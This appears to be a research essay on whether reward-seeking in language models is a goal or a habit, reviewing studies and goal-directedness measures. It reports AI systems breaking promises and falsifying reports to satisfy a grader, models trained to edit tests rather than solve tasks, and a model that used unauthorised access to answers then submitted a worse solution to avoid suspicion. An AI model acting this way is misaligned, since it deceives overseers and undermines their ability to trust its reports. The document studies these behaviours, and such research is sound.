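Suppose three models have learned to write code that passes its tests. The first does so because the user wants working code, the second because passing the tests earns reward, and the third out of habit. As long as the tests check for what the user wants, all three write the same code and get the same score. Training therefore does not favour one over another, and we can't tell them apart by watching them do more of the same work.

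In simpler cases of the same problem, one program learned to run to the right through a game level instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward, and a program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Developers can expose such errors by moving the coin or using X-rays from a new hospital. But testing in new situations does not expose a reward-seeking model, because a model that predicts its grader correctly will score well in those too.

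Changing what the three coding models believe about reward can distinguish them. If they learned that the tests no longer affected their reward, the first would still write working code for the user, the second would stop trying to pass the tests, and the third would keep trying out of habit.

### Why the model's own reasoning is not enough

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some mention a grader in it. Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts. They acted in line with the grader in 39 to 42%, so they sometimes did so without writing any reasoning about it.

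A model's reasoning can also justify behaviour that has another cause. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, to follow written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through this training, the models with the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b without the rules. By the end, the rates were about the same.

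In 92% of the harmful answers from models with the rules, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Without the rules, the figure was 34%. The reward had changed the models' behaviour, but their reasoning usually justified it by reinterpreting the rules. Khursheed and colleagues changed the rewards but not the models' beliefs about them, so either a trained habit or reward-seeking could explain the behaviour.

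The easiest way to change a model's belief about what is rewarded is to state the new belief in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues told models that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The models often ignored this unless the prompt also told them to think about it. Some models recognised that they were being tested, and in one transcript GPT-5.5 chose the users' style for that reason.

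The researchers reject this method for comparing checkpoints, partly because it did not show reward-seeking increasing during o3's training. That argument is somewhat circular, since the increase was what they wanted to measure. But they also found that the late checkpoint responded less to instructions in general, which would reduce its response to the prompt whether or not it sought reward.

### Teaching a model a false belief

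Their main method is to train the model on invented documents. It has four steps:

1. The researchers describe a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership wants for-loops. These are two ways to build a list in the programming language Python, the first in one line and the second in several.
2. A language model turns this description into about 4,600 documents for each authority, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. Each set contains about 10 million tokens.
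3. The researchers train one copy of the model to predict the text of both sets, as in pretraining. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, with prompts that do not mention the preferences, and the researchers compare how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what the authorities prefer but never how AI models behave, because a model might imitate such a description. The researchers chose questions of style that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and code that handles errors or stops when one occurs. The other authorities were people who use language models for coding, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European Union law.

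An earlier version of the experiment described only one authority's preference, and it failed. Test models trained to please particular authorities changed their coding style by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and used comprehensions.

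Similarly, a model whose only goal was to help users might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. Giving the grader and another authority opposite preferences is meant to prevent this inference.

Let $p_1$ be the share of answers that use a given style in the copy whose documents have the grader preferring it. Let $p_2$ be the share in the copy whose documents have the other authority preferring it. The gap between the two copies is

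$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 40%, the odds are 4 and about 0.67. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of these odds, $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. A positive gap means the grader has more influence than the other authority. A gap of zero means they have equal influence, which could be none.

The formula uses log-odds because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. A four-point rise from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds by about 5, while a four-point rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by about 1.2.

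To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. For example, when the documents gave the grader and users conflicting preferences, the two copies of the grader-pleasing version differed by 81 percentage points in their use of comprehensions.

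On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training moved it only part of the way towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that a gap measured in a single version is hard to interpret, and that differences between versions of the same model are more reliable. The researchers also suspect that their brief training taught only surface patterns, so the check does not prove that the method would detect a deeper tendency.

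### The broken promise

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

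The increase was uneven across tasks. On tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the grader had gained relative to users.

A separate experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to finish a programming task with an editing tool that required administrator rights. A supervisor would grant those rights only if the model promised never to use the tool, so it could finish only by breaking its promise. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise, from about 300 attempts per figure.

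| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing. Nearly all the change therefore came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. We would expect this if the model had already assumed that finishing was rewarded. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and broke it.

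The result was similar in a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The two copies of the early checkpoint differed little, but those of the late one differed greatly.

Both copies started with the same habits, and neither received any reward between training on the documents and taking the test, so a fixed habit does not easily explain these results. They are much stronger evidence than ChatGPT's poems that beliefs about reward can guide behaviour.

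### Did the late checkpoint just remember more?

On coding style, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoint even among answers in which the model had correctly recalled an authority's preference, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each of the three comparisons with the grader. Højmark and colleagues ran this check because the late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning, and so might have followed the grader more often because it recalled them better. But on each of the ten task sets they had added to the original four, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and several sets dropped out entirely. Longer reasoning does not explain the growth either, because on those ten sets the late checkpoint also had the larger gap among answers of similar length.

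A more serious problem is that the models hardly ever mentioned the preferences of the other authorities. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones. The opposing preference can stop a model from assuming that everyone agrees with the grader only if the model takes it into account. A model that did not recall the leadership's preference might use single quotation marks to please the user. The filter does not exclude such answers, because recalling one preference correctly is enough to pass.

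Selective memory could be a sign of what a model is trying to do. The three test versions of gpt-oss-120b were best at recalling the preferences of the authority they had learned to please. The version that pleased the leadership recalled EU law's preference only 27% of the time after training on documents about both the leadership and the law, but every time after training on the documents about the law alone. In 18% of its answers, it recalled both preferences but gave the one the leadership would like.

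The documents about different authorities may also differ in how believable they are. A grader that checks quotation marks is more believable than a chief executive who cares about them, and this could inflate the grader's lead at any one checkpoint. It explains the growth in that lead between checkpoints less well, because when researchers asked both checkpoints to rate the documents' realism, the late one gave slightly lower ratings for all four authorities than the early one did.

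The evidence of growth comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. Training on documents also alters the model, and the researchers did not check broadly for other changes in its behaviour. They had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked, so if it found no gap in an unfamiliar model, they could not tell whether the model did not seek reward or the method had failed. A more capable model might also realise that someone had implanted the belief and hide its reaction.

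### Models that learned to exploit tests

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models for a further experiment. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the tests instead of solving the tasks.

Højmark and colleagues used the same procedure to test the two models and their original versions. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the version that exploited tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The rise may have been smaller for Kimi K2.5 because the documents were about OpenAI, and another company developed the model. These figures cover only the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks. The other two style features showed the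 same trend on those tasks, as did most results on the other task sets.

If a model had learned only to edit tests, there would be no reason for a grader's preference for comprehensions to affect its behavior. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger shift suggests that training had taught the models something more general about satisfying graders.

OpenAI released the original gpt-oss-120b to the public, so its 33-point figure shows that sensitivity to the grader is not limited to unfinished checkpoints or models that researchers have trained to cheat. But the measurement can vary a lot between released models, as the original Kimi K2.5's figure was only 2 points.

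### Signs of a grader in the activations

Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of the reinforcement learning episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor on the model's activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader. This happened even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it, so reading only the model's reasoning would have missed these cases.

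A model can be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness. Anthropic's evidence from Claude Fable 5 bears more directly on reward-seeking. Probes on the model's activations could distinguish easily exploited training tasks from others, and the distinction became clearer as training went on. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. Steering can also lower reward just by disrupting a model, so this result supports reward-seeking only if the vector has a larger effect than a random one of the same size.

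Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is close to goal-directed avoidance, since the model anticipated a bad reaction and chose a safer output. But it did so to hide an exploit, not because it found the output hard to produce.

### How much of this applies to chat models?

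These results give little direct evidence on whether ChatGPT rhymed to avoid low scores. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and they chose coding partly because they expected reward-seeking to be strongest there. They think a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but follow rules of thumb in ordinary chat about what satisfies users. They also allow that an RLHF-tuned chat model might instead be most aware of reward in conversation.

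The effect is probably weaker in chat. A coding model can often read or run the tests that decide its reward, but a model writing a poem during RLHF sees no score or marking scheme, and training can shift its probabilities without giving it any belief about the grader. The models in these experiments also reason before they answer, which gives them a chance to recall what a grader prefers, whereas ChatGPT wrote its rhyming poems without reasoning first.

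If reward-seeking grows with the amount of reinforcement learning, as the o3 results suggest, we would expect less of it in early chat models. Newer chat models may show more, because developers now also train them on coding and agent tasks, and a tendency learned there could carry over to conversation. The o3 experiments do not show whether it does.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports an experiment closer to RLHF. According to Højmark and colleagues, the experiment gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models acted on them. A model can therefore learn a reward model's preferences from documents and apply them. But this alone doesn't show that RLHF normally gives models a motive to please reward models, because a model might instead take those preferences as evidence of what users like. This happened in the earlier version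 of the coding experiment, which described only one authority.

### A belief test for the retreat to rhyme

The same method could test the avoidance explanation in poetry. Researchers would take an RLHF-tuned chat model that often rhymes when a user asks for a poem without rhyme, make two copies, and train each on a different set of documents. In the first set, graders of AI-written poetry give high scores to unfamiliar forms such as free verse and low scores to rhymed quatrains, while readers prefer the quatrains. The second set reverses these preferences. Both sets mention the two forms equally often, contain no poems, and do not describe what AI models write.

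The researchers would then ask both copies for poems, some without rhyme and some in any form, without mentioning graders or giving any reward. If rhyming is only a habit, the copies should rhyme about equally often. If the model writes what it thinks will score well, the tendency to fall back on rhyme should weaken or reverse in the first copy and persist in the second. For example, if the first copy rhymed in 35% of its poems and the second in 85%, the difference in log-odds would be about 2.4.

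Such a gap would be evidence of reward-seeking but not of avoidance, because a model could follow graders' tastes without any sense of which forms it is likely to get wrong. To test for avoidance, the researchers would need another pair of documents in which the graders have the same tastes and differ only in how they treat failed attempts.

Recall the invented example in which familiar verse always scores 0.9, while unfamiliar verse succeeds 60% of the time and averages only 0.6. If a lenient grader gave failed attempts 0.8 instead of 0, that average would become

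$$0.6\cdot 1+0.4\cdot 0.8=0.92$$

and unfamiliar verse would be the better choice. For an unfamiliar form that the model writes well 98% of the time, the same leniency would raise the average only from 0.98 to 0.996, and the model would have had no reason to avoid that form in the first place.

The researchers could measure the model's success rate in each form beforehand. If the model avoids risk, documents about lenient graders should make it try difficult forms more often but have little effect on easy ones. If it follows graders' tastes regardless of risk, leniency should not affect difficult forms more than easy ones.

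As controls, the researchers should run the base model through the same test and ask both copies for rhymed poems too, as in the earlier proposals. They should also train another version of the chat model specifically to please poetry graders. If even that version ignored the documents, a null result for the original model would mean little. This check matters especially for poems because models in the coding experiments could often state an implanted belief when asked but did not always use it in a task.

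If the controls worked and the original model showed no gap, it could still be avoiding free verse because it expects its own attempts to be bad, without considering a grader. To test this, the researchers could give two copies of the model different documents about its skill. In one set, critics would praise its free verse, and in the other they would call it clumsy. The researchers would then count how often each copy chose free verse when the user left the form open. The second copy might also start writing badly to match its reputation, so they would have to compare the quality of the copies' free verse separately from how often they chose it.

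## When is it right to call this a goal?

Suppose a chat model rhymed less after training on documents in which graders prefer free verse. One researcher might say that the model wants high scores, and another only that information about graders affects its poems. They could agree about every poem and still disagree about whether to say "wants". Gwern used a stronger word, "afraid", based only on ChatGPT's poems. Whether such a word is justified depends on how much the speaker means to claim.

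### Three claims, from weak to strong

The weakest claim is that researchers can predict the model's behaviour well by assuming it has a goal. A record of the model's choices is enough to support this claim, as long as the record includes situations where the goal and a simple habit would lead to different choices.

A stronger claim is that the model represents an outcome and that this representation guides its choices. Researchers who find the representation with a probe also have to change it and check that the model's choices change to match, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

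The strongest claim is that the model pursues the outcome in new situations and by new means. To test this, researchers have to block the model's usual way of reaching the outcome, or change which actions lead to it, and see whether the model finds another way without further training.

The weakest claim that ChatGPT rhymes to avoid bad ratings requires that describing it as avoiding bad ratings predicts its poems better than describing it as rhyming. The stronger claim requires activations that track the expected rating and change the verse when researchers alter them. The strongest requires ChatGPT to stop rhyming if rhyme led to bad ratings, and to find another way to avoid them.

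### The intentional stance

The weakest claim is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. He called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples based on Dennett's. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. For a thermostat, "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants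 to win" is short and useful. An entirely reactive system can therefore satisfy the weakest claim, and doing so is no evidence of planning.

The standard objection is that goals of this kind are too easy to find. We can say that a stone's goal is to do exactly what it does, or that ChatGPT's goal is to write the poems it writes. These goals fit perfectly because they only restate the behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their own measure has this problem, because any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions. They therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes.

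The usual reply is that a goal must predict the behaviour better, or more briefly, than a list of habits.

### Comparing a goal with a habit

Orseau and colleagues turned this reply into a calculation. A triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and an observer sees only its moves. The triangle might be a device, whose next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it, or an agent that heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The observer initially treats the two hypotheses as equally likely, calculates how probable the observed moves are under each, and applies Bayes' rule.

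When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves had a probability of $e^{-11.31}$ if it was an agent and $e^{-18.16}$ if it was a device. The first is about 940 times the second, so the observer should be 99.9% sure that the triangle is an agent. When the triangle followed the walls, the device explanation fit its moves much better. A rule to turn when a wall is in front predicts those moves without a goal, though Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls".

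Shorter device descriptions get larger starting weights. In the general version of the method, a description that is $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a long list of special cases starts with much less weight than a short rule.

The verdict also depends on which explanations the observer considers. In one run, the triangle changed its target partway through. Treating it as an agent with one fixed goal explained its moves much worse than treating it as a device, but treating it as an agent that could change its goal explained them much better than either. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

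ChatGPT's rhyming resembles the wall-following. The description "rhymes when asked for a poem" is short and correctly predicts that ChatGPT will rhyme even when the user has forbidden it. "Avoids bad ratings" predicts this only if we also assume that the reward model did not penalize the broken instruction. If we consider only the poems, a habit explains the rhyming better than a goal does.

### A measure of goal-directedness

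MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given outcome than by guessing at random. For a single choice among $n$ options, their score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

$$\mathrm{MEG}=\max_{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\lambda(d\mid s)\big]-\ln\frac{1}{n},\qquad \pi_\lambda(d\mid s)\propto e^{\lambda U(d,s)}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $d$ is the choice, and $U(d,s)$ is how good the expected outcome would be if the system had the goal in question. The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ describes an imaginary system that pursues that goal, and $\lambda$ sets how reliably it picks the better option. We choose the $\lambda$ that best predicts the real system.

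In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese on the left or the right, each equally often. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model of a cheese-seeking mouse that best fits this behaviour also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average log-probability it gives the mouse's choices is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2$, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score about 0.69, the maximum. One that always turned right would score 0, because assuming that it wants cheese does not help to predict its choices.

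Suppose half of a model's users ask for rhyme and half for free verse. A model that always rhymes scores 0 for the goal of pleasing them, however good its rhymes are, and one that follows the request 80% of the time scores 0.19. If every user wanted rhyme, a model that always rhymed and a model that tried to please would both score 0.69. The measure can therefore separate a goal from a habit only if achieving the goal sometimes requires a different action from the habitual one.

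A mouse that always ran from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MEG scores seeking and avoiding the same way. So in principle it can also measure avoidance of low ratings.

MEG scores are lower for outcomes that are easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a grid experiment, the best possible strategy's score fell, because more ways of moving would have reached the target. Many kinds of poem get a decent rating, so getting decent ratings is weak evidence that a model is pursuing them. The researchers tested MEG only in this small grid and warn that calculating it may need too much computing power for large problems.

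### Which goal, exactly?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because any goal can be described in more detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese in a maze might want that piece or any cheese, and might want to eat it now or save it for later. Its behaviour in one maze fits all of these goals. A tuned model that seems to avoid free verse might likewise be avoiding low scores, complaints from users, clumsy lines or text unlike its training examples.

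They also point out that the measures assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Such calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Similarly, Claude Mythos Preview once submitted a worse solution so that nobody would suspect an exploit. Judged by its score alone, it would seem to have been only weakly pursuing high scores.

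The argument about detail is a good reason not to speak of a model's one true goal, but it is a weaker objection to comparing two particular goals. If an experiment gives high scores to clumsy lines, the model's choices can support one explanation over the other, even if they don't settle finer distinctions.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

Behaviour can also mislead because a wrong move may be sensible for a system with wrong information. Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore compared a model's moves with its internal map in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave gpt-oss-20b a grid written as text and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. A probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. It usually placed the goal within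 about two squares of its true position.

On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Many errors may have come from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. But with only four possible moves, some of these matches must be luck. Overall, the real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87% against 83%.

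Arghal and colleagues then tried to change the map by copying in activations from a grid where the goal or the model's own position was different. Doing this at one layer, at the positions where the probe had worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations at every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or the token just before the move. Replacing that much is not very different from showing the model another grid. The researchers therefore found a representation of the goal but did not establish that the model uses it to choose moves. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhymes is better on this point, because suppressing the planned word changed the line.

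In another test, the model fetched a key every time a locked door blocked the way. When there was no door to unlock, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. Someone who saw only those moves might conclude that the model wanted the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A tuned model's tendency to rhyme could be a similar association, strong enough to compete with the instruction in the prompt.

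### Would the model find another way?

The strongest claim is closest to the definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which is roughly a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects on the world. For example, if a trapdoor sent every mouse that turned left to the right-hand side, a mouse that knew about the trapdoor and wanted the cheese on the right could turn left, while a mouse with a habit of turning right would still turn right.

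To show a goal rather than a habit, a language model has to adapt before it receives any new reward, since retraining would weaken a habit too. The late checkpoint of o3 did this when it changed its coding choices to match invented documents about its grader. There is no comparable result for poems.

MacDermott and colleagues distinguish true goals from spurious ones. A true goal still predicts a system's behaviour when circumstances change, while a spurious one only happened to fit the original circumstances. For example, "please raters" could be a spurious goal for a model that learned to rhyme from raters who liked rhyme, if the model would keep rhyming for raters who dislike it.

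### When a model does less than it can

A model can also fall short of the goal in its prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared models' performance on a task with what their separately measured abilities should allow:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

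In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. A single measurement of a 10 cm block was typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of nine measurements by about 0.3 cm. To find $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 17 cm, and the model's towers 16.5 cm, the model would score 0.75.

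Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. Most of the eight did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. All eight measured each block fewer times when they also had to build something than when they only had to find its height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one.

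The score measures how much of its ability a model uses, rather than how well it performs. When the models had to plan two towers of equal height and build them despite random disturbances, none succeeded perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used nearly all the ability they had. GPT-4o was excellent at building a given set of towers but no better than the others at the whole task, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

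The method assumes that the models made a full effort on the small tasks. If they held back there too, $R_{\text{full}}$ is too low and their scores are too high.

A low score is evidence that the model pursued the assigned goal weakly, but not that it pursued another one. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short. A model that measures each block once might be aiming for a short answer or might have a habit of measuring things once, and the shortfall would be the same. To show that there is a competing goal, researchers would have to name it and separately test whether it predicts the model's behavior, for example by offering a shorter way to take many measurements.

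Even a negative score would not be enough to call this a goal. Suppose a user asks for a poem without rhyme, and choosing line endings at random would succeed 80% of the time. A model that could succeed every time but does so only 10% of the time has a score of $(0.1-0.8)/(1-0.8)$, or −3.5. A habit of rhyming is enough to produce that score, even if the model is not working against the user.

### Reward as a cause and not an aim

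Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people confuse what training does with what the trained model tries to achieve. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded output. This does not imply that the model represents reward or tries to get it. For reward to become the model's goal, the model would need to represent reward while producing outputs that scored well, so that training could strengthen that representation's influence on later outputs.

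The earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar verse supports the first part of this argument, since training moved the model towards familiar verse without the model calculating any average score. Under Turner's argument, training could still instil other goals that correlated with high scores, such as producing neat rhymes, or an aversion to verse that tends to come out clumsy. The argument is therefore mainly an objection to the description "afraid of bad ratings", not to every form of avoidance. It also does not rule out reward-seeking in a particular model, and the results from o3 suggest that training sometimes produces it.

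### Whose goal is it?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character. The character may have beliefs and goals, but the underlying model has none. They add that the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than one fixed in advance, and that each new sentence narrows the range.

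They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had never chosen one. Similarly, a single transcript can make a model appear to have had an aim all along when it did not.

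Generating a reply several times can also help tell the cases apart. Shanahan and colleagues expect invented statements to vary between attempts, and a mistake stored in the model's parameters to stay much the same. ChatGPT's rhyming came back week after week, which shows that it was a stable tendency rather than something a character improvised in one conversation, but not whether it was a habit or a goal.

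The role-play view was meant mainly for base models. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well it holds after reinforcement learning, when the line between the model and its characters may begin to blur. The view also affects whose goal it is more than whether there is evidence of a goal. If a character reliably got round obstacles to avoid low scores, people would have as much reason to predict this as if the goal belonged to the model, and the consequences for them might be the same.

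### A model of a different world

The commenter who disrupted a wedding toast in the 2022 discussion thought tuning only changes which world the model treats its text as describing. On this view, even the section break before an unrelated wedding is just one way the text returns to what is normal in that world.

Another participant put a similar idea in terms of writers. Before producing text, a base model in effect picks a writer's goal $g$:

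$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_g P(g\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{text}\mid g)$$

Tuning shifts the weights $P(g\mid\text{prompt})$ towards goals that raters like. Suppose a base model gives 10% weight to writers who want easy applause and rhyme 95% of the time, and 90% to writers who rhyme 40% of the time. It will rhyme in about 46% of its poems. If tuning raises the first weight to 95%, it will rhyme in about 92%, even though each kind of writer rhymes as often as before. The goals in this formula belong to the imagined writers, and the model only predicts them.

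Random numbers fit this picture poorly. One reply asked which writer's goal would make 97 the best random number. The commenter with the wedding toast also found the numbers the hardest case, and worried that the theory might explain too much. This is the triviality objection again, since one can describe any output as an accurate prediction of some world, just as one can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. An explanation based on a changed world therefore also has to predict better or more briefly than a list of habits.

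The imitations of Whitman are a rough test of the theory. GPT-4's prompt contained 17 unrhymed poems. If each multiplied the odds of a world of unrhymed verse by only ten, together they would multiply them by $10^{17}$, and a model that was only predicting more of the same document should have stopped rhyming. GPT-4 mostly kept rhyming. A defender of the theory could reply that the examples came from the user, and that in the tuned model's world an assistant answers in quatrains whatever the user pastes in, but this explanation differs little from saying that the model has a habit of answering in quatrains.

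### "Afraid" and "wants"

In ordinary use, "afraid" implies that someone expects a bad outcome, tries harder to escape as it becomes more likely, and feels something unpleasant. None of the experiments provides evidence about feelings. A looser use could drop the unpleasant feeling, but ChatGPT's poems would still have to depend on an internal estimate of bad ratings, and nobody has found one. The description "afraid" also predicts ChatGPT's behavior less accurately than "rhymes when asked for a poem".

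One way to keep such words is to apply them to a character the model plays. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan recalls his earlier suggestion that role-play permits anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity". But ChatGPT's cheerful ballads do not portray a character who is "afraid" of a bad rating. Milder words need the same caution. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether models become less "impatient" when a step comes last in a task, but they measured how much of its ability a model used.

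Saying that a model "wants" something is a weaker claim than saying it is "afraid", and the evidence for it varies by case. "ChatGPT wants to rhyme" predicts its poems well, but so does "ChatGPT usually rhymes", which is no longer. "The late checkpoint of o3 wants to satisfy its grader" is better supported, at least for coding tasks, because its choices on those tasks changed with what it had learned about the grader.
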